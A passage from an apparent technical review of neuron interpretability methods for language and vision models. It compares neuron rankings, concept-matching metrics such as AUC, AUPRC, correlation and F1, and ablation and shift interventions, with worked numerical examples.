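The team trained the probes on ordinary sentences and copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words, then tested them on sentence pairs from separate grammar benchmarks. A probe that had only learned to spot these artificial changes would probably have failed on the new pairs. But random sets of neurons also did well, so the result is better evidence that information about grammaticality is widespread than that ten particular neurons contain it.

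### Value alone and value in a set

The example with the copied neuron also shows why two careful measurements of a neuron's value can conflict. One measures how well the neuron predicts alone. The other measures how much accuracy a probe loses when the researcher removes the neuron and retrains the probe on the rest. With all three neurons, the probe is right for 98.7% of texts:

| Neuron | Accuracy alone | Accuracy lost by removing it | Order in which a GAUSSIAN-style search adds it |
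|---|---|---|---|
| Steady neuron | 97.7% | 0 points | 1st |
| Its copy | 97.7% | 0 points | 3rd |
| Third neuron | 84.1% | 1.0 point | 2nd |

Removing either the steady neuron or its copy alone does not change accuracy, because the other supplies the same information. By this measure, the third neuron is the most important, although it is the worst predictor. Removing both copies would lower accuracy by 14.6 points.

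In a layer with 768 neurons, a search that adds neurons one at a time could place two neurons with identical activations near opposite ends of the ranking. The two are tied until the search picks one, after which the other adds nothing and drops to the end. A low position in this kind of ranking therefore only means that the neuron adds little to those already chosen.

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. A neuron's accuracy on its own shows how good a detector it is, while the accuracy lost by removing it shows whether a probe can do without it. That loss also depends on which other neurons are available, so it can change when a researcher studies two layers together instead of one. The researcher can retrain the probe after removing a neuron, but the language model doesn't get retrained, so the probe's loss doesn't predict the damage to the model.

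A practical compromise is to shrink the set gradually, which Gurnee and colleagues call adaptive thresholding. They train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain the probe on the remainder and repeat. If one of two copies is dropped early, the retrained probe can put full weight on the other. This method would usually keep one copy and the third neuron, which is the best pair for prediction. It wouldn't find every neuron that responds to French, because it discards copies by design.

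### Agreement between rankings

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) that the accuracy of a top-k probe is a poor way to judge rankings. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from BERT's neurons. With 30 neurons, the probes scored 92% when the neurons were chosen by mean difference and 81% when they were chosen at random. With 100 neurons, the scores were 96% and 92%, so the ranking mattered little. Choosing neurons by a linear probe's weights, trained with an L2 penalty, gave the highest scores, 95% and 98%. They suspected that this test favours neurons selected by a linear probe, because the test itself uses one.

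They proposed a vote instead, hypothesizing that neurons found by several methods are more informative. The six methods were the mean difference, the GAUSSIAN ranking, three linear probes (with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty and both), and a method that compares when a neuron is highly active with when the concept is present. They measured the overlap between two methods by dividing the number of neurons in both top lists by the number in at least one. A method's score was its average overlap with the other five.

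The mean difference had the highest score, 0.269, followed by the probe with both penalties at 0.258 and the L1 probe at 0.240. The L2 probe, which had given the best accuracy, scored 0.177. GAUSSIAN scored lowest of the methods at 0.086, but still above random lists at 0.021. In a second version of the vote, which gave more weight to neurons near the top of each list, the mean difference again scored highest and GAUSSIAN lowest.

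Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, though Fan and colleagues report this of the methods in general. The mean difference overlapped by up to 66% with the probe that used both penalties, and that probe overlapped by up to 64% with the L1 probe. The average overlap is much lower, at 0.269, which means that two lists of equal length share about 42% of their neurons.

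Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and these methods are not independent. Three of the six are versions of one linear probe. Ranking by mean difference is also closely related to ranking with an L1 penalty. When all the weights are zero, the benefit of giving a neuron a small weight is proportional to its covariance with the label. That covariance is p(1 − p) times the neuron's mean difference, where p is the share of positive examples. The L1 penalty per unit of weight is the same for every neuron, so as the penalty weakens, the first neuron to receive any weight is the one with the largest mean difference, unless the researcher has standardized the activations. This may explain some of the overlap between the methods.

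A group of similar methods can also outvote a better one. Suppose three methods select the same ten neurons and a fourth selects ten others. Each of the three has an average overlap of 0.67 with the other methods, and the fourth has 0. The scores would be the same even if only the fourth had found the right neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend including many methods with different theoretical foundations.

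To show how to use the vote, they invented a ranking that divides each neuron's mean difference by its range of activations when the concept is present. The ranking scored well, which they took as a reason to trust it. But it overlapped most with the ordinary mean difference, so it would probably have scored well even if the two shared a fault.

The GAUSSIAN ranking is a more direct test of whether agreement indicates correctness. It came last in the vote, but Antverg and Belinkov had found it to be the best ranking for small sets of neurons, even with a LINEAR probe. The L2 probe also did much better on accuracy than in the vote. Agreement therefore doesn't reliably identify the neurons that predict best. It might be better at identifying the neurons that a model uses, since the mean difference won the vote and also did well in interventions on multilingual BERT. However, one method is weak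 evidence for this.

All six methods also used the same labelled examples, so a flaw in those examples could skew all their results, as with the arXiv title neuron.

Agreement is more convincing when the methods rely on different kinds of evidence. In 2026, Shilov and colleagues compared two ways of finding the MLP neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. Earlier work had identified 28 neurons in one layer by learning which directions in the model's activity affect its answers, then choosing the neurons whose output weights matched those directions. Shilov's team ranked neurons by a score that takes less compute, the size of the activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely answer. This recovered 17 of the 28 neurons and, for related questions, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

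These figures depend on how one counts. Shilov and colleagues examined the 40 top-ranked neurons for each kind of question. If all 40 are counted, the weekday neurons include 93% of the earlier list but also 26 that weren't on it, so the overlap by the measure used in the vote is only 34%. For addition, the top 40 include 61% of the earlier list, but the overlap is almost the same, at 33%. The team treats the match as a reason to find candidates with the score that takes less compute, and then tests those candidates by intervening on the model.

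## Choosing a metric for the claim that a neuron represents a concept

Researchers rank neurons by holding a concept fixed and looking for the best neuron. To learn what a neuron represents, they hold the neuron fixed and look for the best concept. They use the same metrics for both tasks, but a metric that suits one can give wrong answers in the other.

### The best neuron and the best concept

Suppose two neurons have these mean differences for two concepts:

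| | French | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

By mean difference, French is the better concept for neuron 1, and legal text is the better concept for neuron 2. But someone using the same metric to find the best neuron for legal text would pick neuron 1, because its mean difference for legal text is 5 and neuron 2's is only 1. The mean difference here supports the claim that legal text is the best description of neuron 2, but not the claim that neuron 2 is the best neuron for legal text.

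Now suppose the standard deviations of neurons 1 and 2 are 10 and 1. Dividing each row by its neuron's standard deviation gives 1 and 0.5 for neuron 1, and 0.5 and 1 for neuron 2. Neuron 2 now ranks first for legal text. Each neuron's best concept stays the same, because dividing a whole row by the same positive number doesn't change the order of its values.

Correlation adjusts for the neuron and the concept at once. If m is the mean difference, p is the share of inputs where the concept is present, and s is the neuron's standard deviation over all inputs, then

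r = m × √(p(1 − p)) / s

The value of s depends only on the neuron, and p depends only on the concept. If we compare neurons for one concept, p is fixed, so correlation and the mean difference can rank the neurons differently only because s varies. Only variation in p can make the two rankings differ if we instead compare concepts for one neuron, since s is then fixed.

Recent papers do both kinds of search. *MAxBench* (2026) starts from a concept and scores every feature of a sparse autoencoder by its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It tries nine activation thresholds per feature and keeps the best result. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) starts from the neurons of protein language models and assigns each one to the concept with the highest AUC. It also records the highest AUC each neuron reaches when randomly sampled tokens replace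 the concepts, which shows how well a neuron can match a meaningless label.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines the second task as choosing, from a list of candidate concepts, the one whose labels are most similar to the neuron's activations. The search always returns a concept, even if the right one isn't on the list.

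### What low precision or low recall suggests

Precision and recall can show how a concept fails to fit a neuron. If recall is high and precision is low, the neuron fires on nearly every occurrence of the concept and on much else. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons: the neuron responds to a broader concept than the labeled one, or it is polysemantic. Polysemanticity was common among their neurons for compound words such as "social security", which all had higher recall than precision. If precision is high and recall is low, the neuron may respond to a narrower concept, such as French nouns instead of French.

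In Pythia 6.9B, a search for passive verbs found neuron 8915 in layer 8, which had high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, such as "written" in "a letter written by hand". A search for verbs in general found neuron 7566 in layer 9, which had high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, verbs used as adjectives, or certain past participles.

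Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category. Neuron 8915 may still be useful for finding passive verbs if false positives are acceptable, but "passive verbs" is an incomplete description of it.

Precision and recall both depend on the activation threshold. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on passive verbs, 1 on an equal number of prepositions, and 0 elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.5, its precision for passive verbs is 50%, and it looks like a neuron for a broader concept. With a threshold of 3, its precision is 100%. It is therefore worth trying several thresholds before concluding anything about the neuron.

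They also depend on the dataset, as the arXiv title neuron showed. In a dataset of only people, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged the activations for each token in ordinary text, most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

### Two checks on a metric

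*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 metrics that researchers have used, or could use, to judge whether a concept describes a neuron. It begins with a neuron that fires only on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect precision, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" has perfect recall, because the neuron fires on every dog, but only "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall.

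Their paper swaps the names, however. Probing papers treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept, while Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a predictor of the neuron. This exchanges false positives and false negatives:

| Quantity | Name with the neuron as predictor | Name with the concept as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the neuron's firings where the concept is present | Precision | Recall |
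| Share of the concept's occurrences where the neuron fires | Recall | Precision |
| Chance that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than one without it | AUC | Inverse AUC |
| Area under the precision-recall curve as the threshold on the activation varies | AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC |

The definitions in their appendix confirm that "Inverse AUC" is the AUC used in probing papers. Their plain "AUC" divides the inputs by whether the neuron is active and measures how well the concept separates the two groups. F1, correlation and intersection over union (IoU) don't change if the neuron and the concept swap roles. IoU is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The same three researchers went back to the names used in probing papers in their paper on faithful and stable explanations later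 that year, so it is safest to check each paper's formulas.

Each check starts with the correct labels for a neuron and spoils them:

- **Missing labels.** Delete each positive label with a probability of one half. This imitates a concept that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats.
- **Extra labels.** Add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many. This imitates a concept that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that fires on dogs.

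The score should fall in both checks. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed only if its score fell by that much for over 90% of neurons in both checks, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

The real neurons came from six vision and two language settings, all using models or architectures from before 2025. They included hidden neurons of image classifiers, output neurons of GPT-2 that predict particular tokens, and a few linear probes. The simulated neurons fired on between one in 10,000 and about half of all inputs.

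The middle columns show the average share of real neurons whose score fell. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts, where a perfect score is 1. Names follow the probing convention, and where the paper uses a different name, the table gives it in quotation marks.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass | 0.877 |
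| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass | 0.867 |
| AUPRC with the concept as predictor ("AUPRC") | 96% | 99% | Pass | 0.841 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass | 0.814 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass | 0.814 |
| AUPRC ("Inverse AUPRC") | 99% | 96% | Borderline | 0.690 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96% | 59% | Borderline | 0.800 |
| Balanced accuracy ("Inverse Balanced Accuracy") | 64% | 100% | Fail | 0.809 |
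| Recall ("Precision") | 46% | 100% | Fail | 0.804 |
| AUC ("Inverse AUC") | 53% | 100% | Fail | 0.757 |
| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | Fail | 0.695 |
| Balanced accuracy with the concept as predictor ("Balanced Accuracy") | 99% | 54% | Fail | 0.798 |
| AUC with the concept as predictor ("AUC") | 95% | 59% | Fail | 0.765 |
| Precision ("Recall") | 99% | 0% | Fail | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | Fail | 0.661 |
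| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail | 0.721 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random sample | 80% | 60% | Fail | 0.342 |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail | 0.085 |

A reader who sees that AUPRC passed and computes it the usual way, from a neuron's activations, will be using the borderline version. That version failed one simulation, in which the concept was present in about half of the inputs. Doubling the positive labels there makes the concept present in almost every input, so precision is close to 1 at any threshold and the area stays close to 1.

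A top-and-random sample is half inputs that activate the neuron most and half random inputs. It reduces labelling, but it rarely reveals that a concept is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 random inputs. If the extra labels from an overly broad concept cover 0.1% of the dataset, the chance that any of the 25 has one is about 2.5%, and in the simulation the correlation fell 2.7% of the time. They say the method can still work if the calculation corrects for the oversampling.

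Studies that show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly have a similar weakness, because they measure only precision. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) instead uses human ratings to estimate how well an explanation fits the neuron's activations across all inputs. A statistical method for combining the ratings reduced the number needed by about a factor of five.

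Some metrics that passed on average had weak results in individual settings. For the output neurons of a place classifier, deleting labels lowered F1 for only 57% of neurons and the passing version of AUPRC for 84%. The same five metrics passed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the randomly spoiled labels with real narrower and broader categories from the dictionary WordNet, so the checks don't seem to depend on the spoiled labels being random.

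### Why the mean difference misses deleted labels

Suppose a concept is present in 0.1% of inputs, and a neuron detects it perfectly, with an activation of 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest. The difference between the neuron's mean activation with the concept and without it is 1.

Now delete half of the positive labels. The neuron still has an activation of 1 on every input that keeps its label, so the average on positives is still 1. The other half, 0.05% of the dataset, joins the negatives, which now make up 99.95%. Their average rises from 0 to

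0.0005 / 0.9995 ≈ 0.0005

so the mean difference is 0.9995. The wrongly labelled inputs barely count among so many true negatives.

For the correlation, p has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0005, while s still reflects the 0.1% of inputs where the neuron fires:

r = 0.9995 × √(0.0005 × 0.9995) / √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.71

F1 falls too. Precision is now 0.5, because half of the neuron's firings have no label, and recall is still 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The same method gives the scores after doubling the labels:

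| Labels | Precision | Recall | Mean difference | AUC | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half deleted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Doubled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The mean difference and AUC are therefore good for ruling out a concept that is too broad but very poor for ruling out one that is too narrow. With real neurons, the difference in score between the right concept and a narrow part of it can depend on chance, such as whether the deleted examples had slightly higher activations than the others. That would explain why the mean difference fell for only 60% of neurons.

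The problem is mild for common concepts. If the concept were present in half the inputs, deleting half the labels would lower the mean difference from 1 to 0.67.

Researchers still use these scores. *LINE* (2026), which generates explanations for neurons in vision models, tests its explanations with an existing benchmark called CoSy. CoSy uses an image generator to create pictures of the proposed concept, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on control pictures, using AUC and a mean difference. Some control pictures may show the concept, which amounts to missing labels. A score that hardly changes when labels are missing is useful there, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge, but it still can't show that an explanation is too narrow.

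CoSy's mean difference also differs slightly from the one in the table, because it divides by the neuron's standard deviation on the control pictures. Dividing helps only a little if the neuron is noisy. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the perfect neuron, it scores 10 with the correct labels and 9.75 after we delete half of them.

### Neurons with known concepts

The second test uses neurons whose concepts are known in advance, mostly output neurons. For example, an image classifier's output neuron for ambulances should respond to ambulances. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron-concept pair, sorted the pairs by score, and measured how consistently the correct pairs came first. They again used AUPRC, this time over pairs instead of inputs, and averaged it over ten settings.

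Correlation had the highest average score across the ten settings, 0.877, while the mean difference averaged 0.695. Most of that gap comes from the two settings that include broader categories. On the 1,000 classes of the image dataset ImageNet with the correct labels, the mean difference scored 0.9994, practically the same as correlation. Adding 400 broader categories lowered its score to 0.19, but lowered correlation's only to 0.94. In the other setting with broader categories, which used labels from another model, the mean difference scored 0.13. Without these two settings, the averages would be 0.89 for correlation and 0.83 for the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable way to tell unrelated concepts apart, but a bad way to choose between a concept and a broader one that includes it, such as "beagle" and "dog".

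Pooling all the pairs also penalises a metric for differences in scale between neurons. In the example with French and legal text, the mean difference picks the right concept for each neuron. But the pooled order is 10, 5, 1, 0.5, with a wrong pair in second place, so the score would be 0.83 instead of 1. The test mixes the two tasks, so a low score doesn't show which one the metric is bad at.

Cosine similarity was a close second, but it depends on a neuron's average activation. In a model of bird species, adding 1 to every activation lowered the cosine similarity score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other metrics unchanged. The next layer could cancel such a shift by adjusting its constants, so the shift doesn't have to mean anything. Oikarinen and colleagues instead recommend correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting the averages.

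They also combined metrics that fail in opposite directions, as F1 does with precision and recall. The harmonic mean of the two kinds of balanced accuracy passed both checks in the settings they tried.

### When the concept is rare

A high AUC and a low precision can describe the same neuron on the same data. Take a neuron with a d of 3 and normally distributed activations, and put the threshold halfway between its two averages. It fires on 93.3% of positives and 6.7% of negatives, however common the concept is. Precision does depend on how common it is:

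precision = 0.933p / (0.933p + 0.067(1 − p))

If 1% of 10,000 texts contain the concept, the neuron fires on 93 of those 100 texts and on 661 of the other 9,900, so only about 12% of its firings are on texts that contain the concept.

| Metric | Concept in 50% of texts | Concept in 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Recall at the midpoint | 93% | 93% |
| Precision at the midpoint | 93% | 12% |
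| F1 at the midpoint | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| AUPRC | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Correlation | 0.83 | 0.29 |

The midpoint is a poor threshold for a rare concept. Raising the threshold to the neuron's average activation on positive examples would increase precision to 79% but reduce recall to 50%. No threshold would restore the balanced result of 93% precision and 93% recall.

Correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.29 even though the neuron separates the two classes as well as before. This doesn't affect how neurons rank for one concept, but it can change which concept is chosen for a neuron. For example, if the neuron with a d of 3 for the 1% concept also has a d of 1 for a concept present in half of the texts, the two metrics lead to different choices. AUC is higher for the rare concept, at about 0.98 compared with 0.76, because the neuron detects that concept better. Correlation is higher for the common concept,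 at 0.45 compared with 0.29, because that concept better predicts the neuron's activation, accounting for 20% of the variance compared with 8% for the rare one.

This distinction helps with a long-running argument about AUC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned that the ROC curve, whose area is the AUC, can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise attribute most of the failures in their checks to rare concepts. But Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue that AUC is the more dependable measure because it doesn't change with class balance. In one of their simulations, the same classifier at the same threshold had a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

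AUC is a good measure of how well a neuron separates two classes, especially when comparing datasets with different class proportions. It does not show that a concept accounts for most of a neuron's activity, because a neuron can have an AUC of 0.98 even when seven in eight of its firings are on inputs without the concept.

AUPRC isn't automatically the better choice for rare concepts either. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both as averages over the positive examples. For a positive example with activation t, let FPR(t) be the share of negatives with a higher activation, and let fire(t) be the share of all inputs with a higher activation. Then

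AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of FPR(t) / fire(t)

Dividing by fire(t) gives more weight to false positives among the highest activations, because few inputs have activations that high. Swapping a positive with the negative ranked just above it improves AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it improves AUPRC most near the top. AUPRC therefore suits someone who will read only the texts with the highest activations. It is much less suitable for someone who must find every occurrence of the concept, even when the concept is rare.

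McDermott and colleagues also showed that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In their simulation, 5% of examples were positive in one group and 1% in the other. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and under one procedure it made predictions for the second group worse. Choosing a neuron by AUPRC could similarly favour one that detects a concept in text where the concept is common but misses it elsewhere. Computing AUPRC separately for each kind of text would reveal this.

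Rare concepts also make some metrics hard to estimate. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of a dataset's 10,000 inputs and a neuron fires on 500. With 95% confidence, the formulas Yan and colleagues derived limit the estimation error to 0.014 for accuracy, 0.06 for precision and 0.43 for AUC. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case limits, but simulations showed a similar pattern. The precision estimate depends on the 500 inputs where the neuron fires, while the AUC and recall estimates depend on the 10 where the concept is present.

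Accuracy is still a poor metric for a rare concept, so it is better to collect more positive examples. Because AUC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, a researcher can measure it on a sample enriched with positives and then compute precision at the concept's real frequency.

Yan and colleagues also suggest resampling the dataset 100 times and repeating the search for the best concept each time. They then report the smallest group of concepts that together won at least 95 of the searches. If that group contains both "dog" and "pet", we can't tell from the data which one describes the neuron.

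### Ranking neurons for a fixed concept

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their checks is necessary but not sufficient. Correlation could pass and still match a neuron to the wrong concept, for example because the right one has no labels. The neurons whose concepts they knew were mostly output neurons, which may differ from hidden ones. None of the 18 metrics measures how a neuron affects the output.

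The checks also don't test which metric best ranks neurons for a fixed concept. They change the labels and keep the neuron the same, so they test how a metric depends on p, which is the same for every neuron in such a ranking. The mean difference may therefore rank neurons well despite failing the checks. Correlation passes them, but it ranks neurons no better than d, because the two give the same order when p is fixed.

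There is little direct evidence on this task. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared ways of choosing sparse autoencoder features for a given concept. On small synthetic problems, choosing the features with the highest F1 came close to the best result from an exhaustive search, but used more features. The results were also scored by F1, so the comparison can't show that F1 was the right metric.

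*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared two methods of finding neurons that distinguish AI-written from human text. The first kept neurons with a statistically significant AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3, and the second kept neurons selected by a probe with an L1 penalty. The two sets hardly overlapped. For each set, the researchers fixed every neuron outside it at its average and measured how much accuracy a full probe lost. The losses were similar, and neither method was clearly better. Many neurons probably carry this information, so there may be no single correct list for a metric to find.

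*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) treats such disagreement as informative. It looks for neurons related to emotions such as fear in a vision-language model and ranks them by several scores, including the standardized difference from neutral examples and how often the neuron is among the top 1% of its layer on the target emotion compared with other emotions. It then combines the rankings, giving a neuron the worst possible rank on any score that left it out. This favours neurons that do fairly well on every score over those that excel on only one, such as a neuron that fires rarely but almost only on fear. That neuron might be the best in the model for someone who needs high precision, so the separate rankings are worth publishing along with the combined one.

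## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

A neuron can score well on every metric described so far without affecting the model's output, so researchers also need to intervene on it by changing its activation. The result depends heavily on the new activation they choose and on which part of the output they measure.

### Choosing the new activation

Ablation tests whether the model needs a neuron by giving it the same activation on every input, so that it can no longer carry any information. The activation is usually set to zero because this cancels whatever the neuron would have added to the next layer, and the main alternative is the neuron's average. A shift tests whether changing the neuron is enough to change the output. It adds a constant to the activation, so that examples of one class look more like examples of another while the differences within the class remain.

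The steady French neuron averages 0.5 on French texts and 0.1 on others. These interventions would change its activation by the following average amounts:

| Intervention | French texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Set to the overall average, with half the texts French | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Set to the overall average, with one text in nine French | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| Shift French texts by the difference between the averages | −0.4 | 0 |

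On balanced data, setting the neuron to its average moves its value on French texts only halfway towards its value on other texts, and changes its value on the other texts just as much. The more French the dataset contains, the closer the average is to the neuron's value on French texts, so a weak effect may only mean that the dataset contained a lot of French. Setting the neuron to its average over non-French texts avoids this.

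Setting a neuron to zero has little effect if its activation is already near zero when the concept is present, as with Llama's English neurons. If a neuron's activation always stays between 9 and 11, however, later layers have never received a zero from it, so any damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than the lost information.

Both kinds of ablation, setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average, are worth trying. The average is the fixed value that gives the smallest mean squared change in the activation. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units of an image network to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that these units can't go below zero and may be at exactly zero on many images. A unit that is at 10 on 5% of images and at 0 on the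 rest has an average of 0.5, a value it never takes.

A shift also can't test whether the model uses a neuron whose average is the same for both classes, because the shift is then zero. Neuron D from the earlier example is one such neuron, with a value of +3 on half the positives and −3 on the other half.

### Changing the grammar of a word

In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov used both ablation and shifting to test the rankings they had compared with probes. They gave multilingual BERT unmasked English, Spanish and French sentences, which it only had to reproduce. For every word that had the attribute being tested, such as gender, they changed the top k neurons in layer 2, 7 or 12 and let the remaining layers run as usual.

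For each of these neurons, the shift was

new activation = old activation + α × (q′ − q)

Here q is the neuron's average for the word's current value, such as masculine, and q′ is its average for the desired value, such as feminine. The multiplier α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell towards 0 further down the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12 on separate data. Low multipliers changed few words as intended, and high ones caused more unrelated errors.

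The interventions were meant to change one attribute and leave the rest of the word alone, so counting errors wasn't enough. The targeted-change measure is the share of all predictions in which the word keeps its dictionary form but gets a different value of the attribute. For example, if an intervention on tense turns "makes" into "made", the change counts, but "make" or "prepared" would count only as an error.

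For Spanish gender in layer 2, they took the 50 neurons that PROBELESS, the ranking by mean difference, had put first:

| Intervention on the 50 neurons | Targeted changes | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 37% | 49% |
| Ablation to zero | 0% | 1% |

In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the error rate, probably because the remaining neurons were enough to reproduce a word the model could see. Someone who had run only this ablation would have concluded that the model doesn't use these neurons. With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation, so the output revealed little about how it handles gender or tense.

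Ablation also didn't clearly separate the rankings, and in some cases a reversed ranking did better than the proper one. Shifting did separate them. Antverg and Belinkov added neurons until the share of targeted changes stopped rising appreciably, then compared the shares. They did this for 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and repeated the experiment on XLM-R and on three models that each handle a single language. The table shows how often each ranking produced the most targeted changes:

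| Model | PROBELESS | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

GAUSSIAN had often done best in the probing tests, but it never came first in either multilingual model. PROBELESS had usually been behind in those tests but now tended to produce more targeted changes with fewer neurons. For Spanish gender in layer 12 of multilingual BERT, PROBELESS reached 35% with 60 neurons, compared with 26% for LINEAR with 130 and 16% for GAUSSIAN with 110.

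LINEAR came first, ahead of PROBELESS, for English tense in every layer of every model. PROBELESS also caused more unrelated errors than the other rankings in multilingual BERT, and Antverg and Belinkov concluded that it tends to select neurons that the model also uses for other attributes.

### A built-in advantage for the mean difference

A serious objection to this comparison is that PROBELESS may have changed more words simply because it shifted the neurons more in total. Each neuron's shift is proportional to q′ − q, its mean difference, and PROBELESS ranks neurons by the size of that difference. It therefore gives the largest multipliers to the neurons with the largest differences. For a two-valued attribute and a given number of neurons, no other ranking can produce a larger total shift.

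The noisy and steady French neurons show how the size of the push can decide the result. Their mean differences are 4 and 0.4, and their standard deviations are 8 and 0.1. Suppose that raising the noisy neuron by one unit changes some output by 0.1, and raising the steady one by one unit changes it by 0.5:

| Size of the shift | Effect of the noisy neuron | Effect of the steady neuron |
|---|---|---|
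| One mean difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One unit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| One standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The steady neuron has the larger effect if both neurons move by one unit, and the noisy neuron has the larger effect in the other two cases.

A shift of one mean difference is still a reasonable choice. It is the average change when a text in another language replaces a French one, so it shows how much of the model's normal response passes through the neuron. By that standard, if the output is equally sensitive to both neurons, the one with the larger mean difference matters more. But this justification is much weaker when the multiplier is 8. On a typical French text, the steady neuron would move from 0.5 to −2.7, which is 28 standard deviations below its average on other texts and would never normally occur in the model.

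The reversed rankings are a weak control for the same reason. Shifting the neurons at the bottom of the PROBELESS ranking had no effect on the output, but their mean differences are the smallest in the layer, so the intervention hardly moved them. PROBELESS also has a higher error rate, as one would expect from larger shifts.

A larger shift can't explain every difference between the rankings, however. For English tense in layer 12 of XLM-R, LINEAR and PROBELESS both reached their plateau with 50 neurons. LINEAR produced 35% targeted changes and PROBELESS 19%, although LINEAR's total shift can't have been larger. PROBELESS's shift might have been so large that it damaged the words instead of changing their tense, so this case doesn't rule out shift size as the explanation.

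A fairer comparison would rescale the shifts so that every ranking moved its neurons by the same total amount, preferably measured in standard deviations. The 2026 work on language neurons in Llama included a similar control, but the 2021 experiments did not. Their results are still good evidence that probing and intervention can favour different rankings, but weaker evidence that the mean difference is the best way to find neurons the model uses.

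### Class selectivity in image networks

Researchers had already met a similar conflict in image classifiers. Many of them looked for units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs, and assumed that these units were important. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption on networks of that period. A unit was either a single neuron or a feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image. They measured class selectivity as

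selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then ablated the units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting loss on test images. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

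Morcos and colleagues got similar results with the selectivity index and with mutual information, so a flaw in the index probably doesn't explain them. The index gives a score of 1 to a unit that responds to only one image, although removing that unit could hardly matter, while its mutual information would be close to zero. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them could be misleading.

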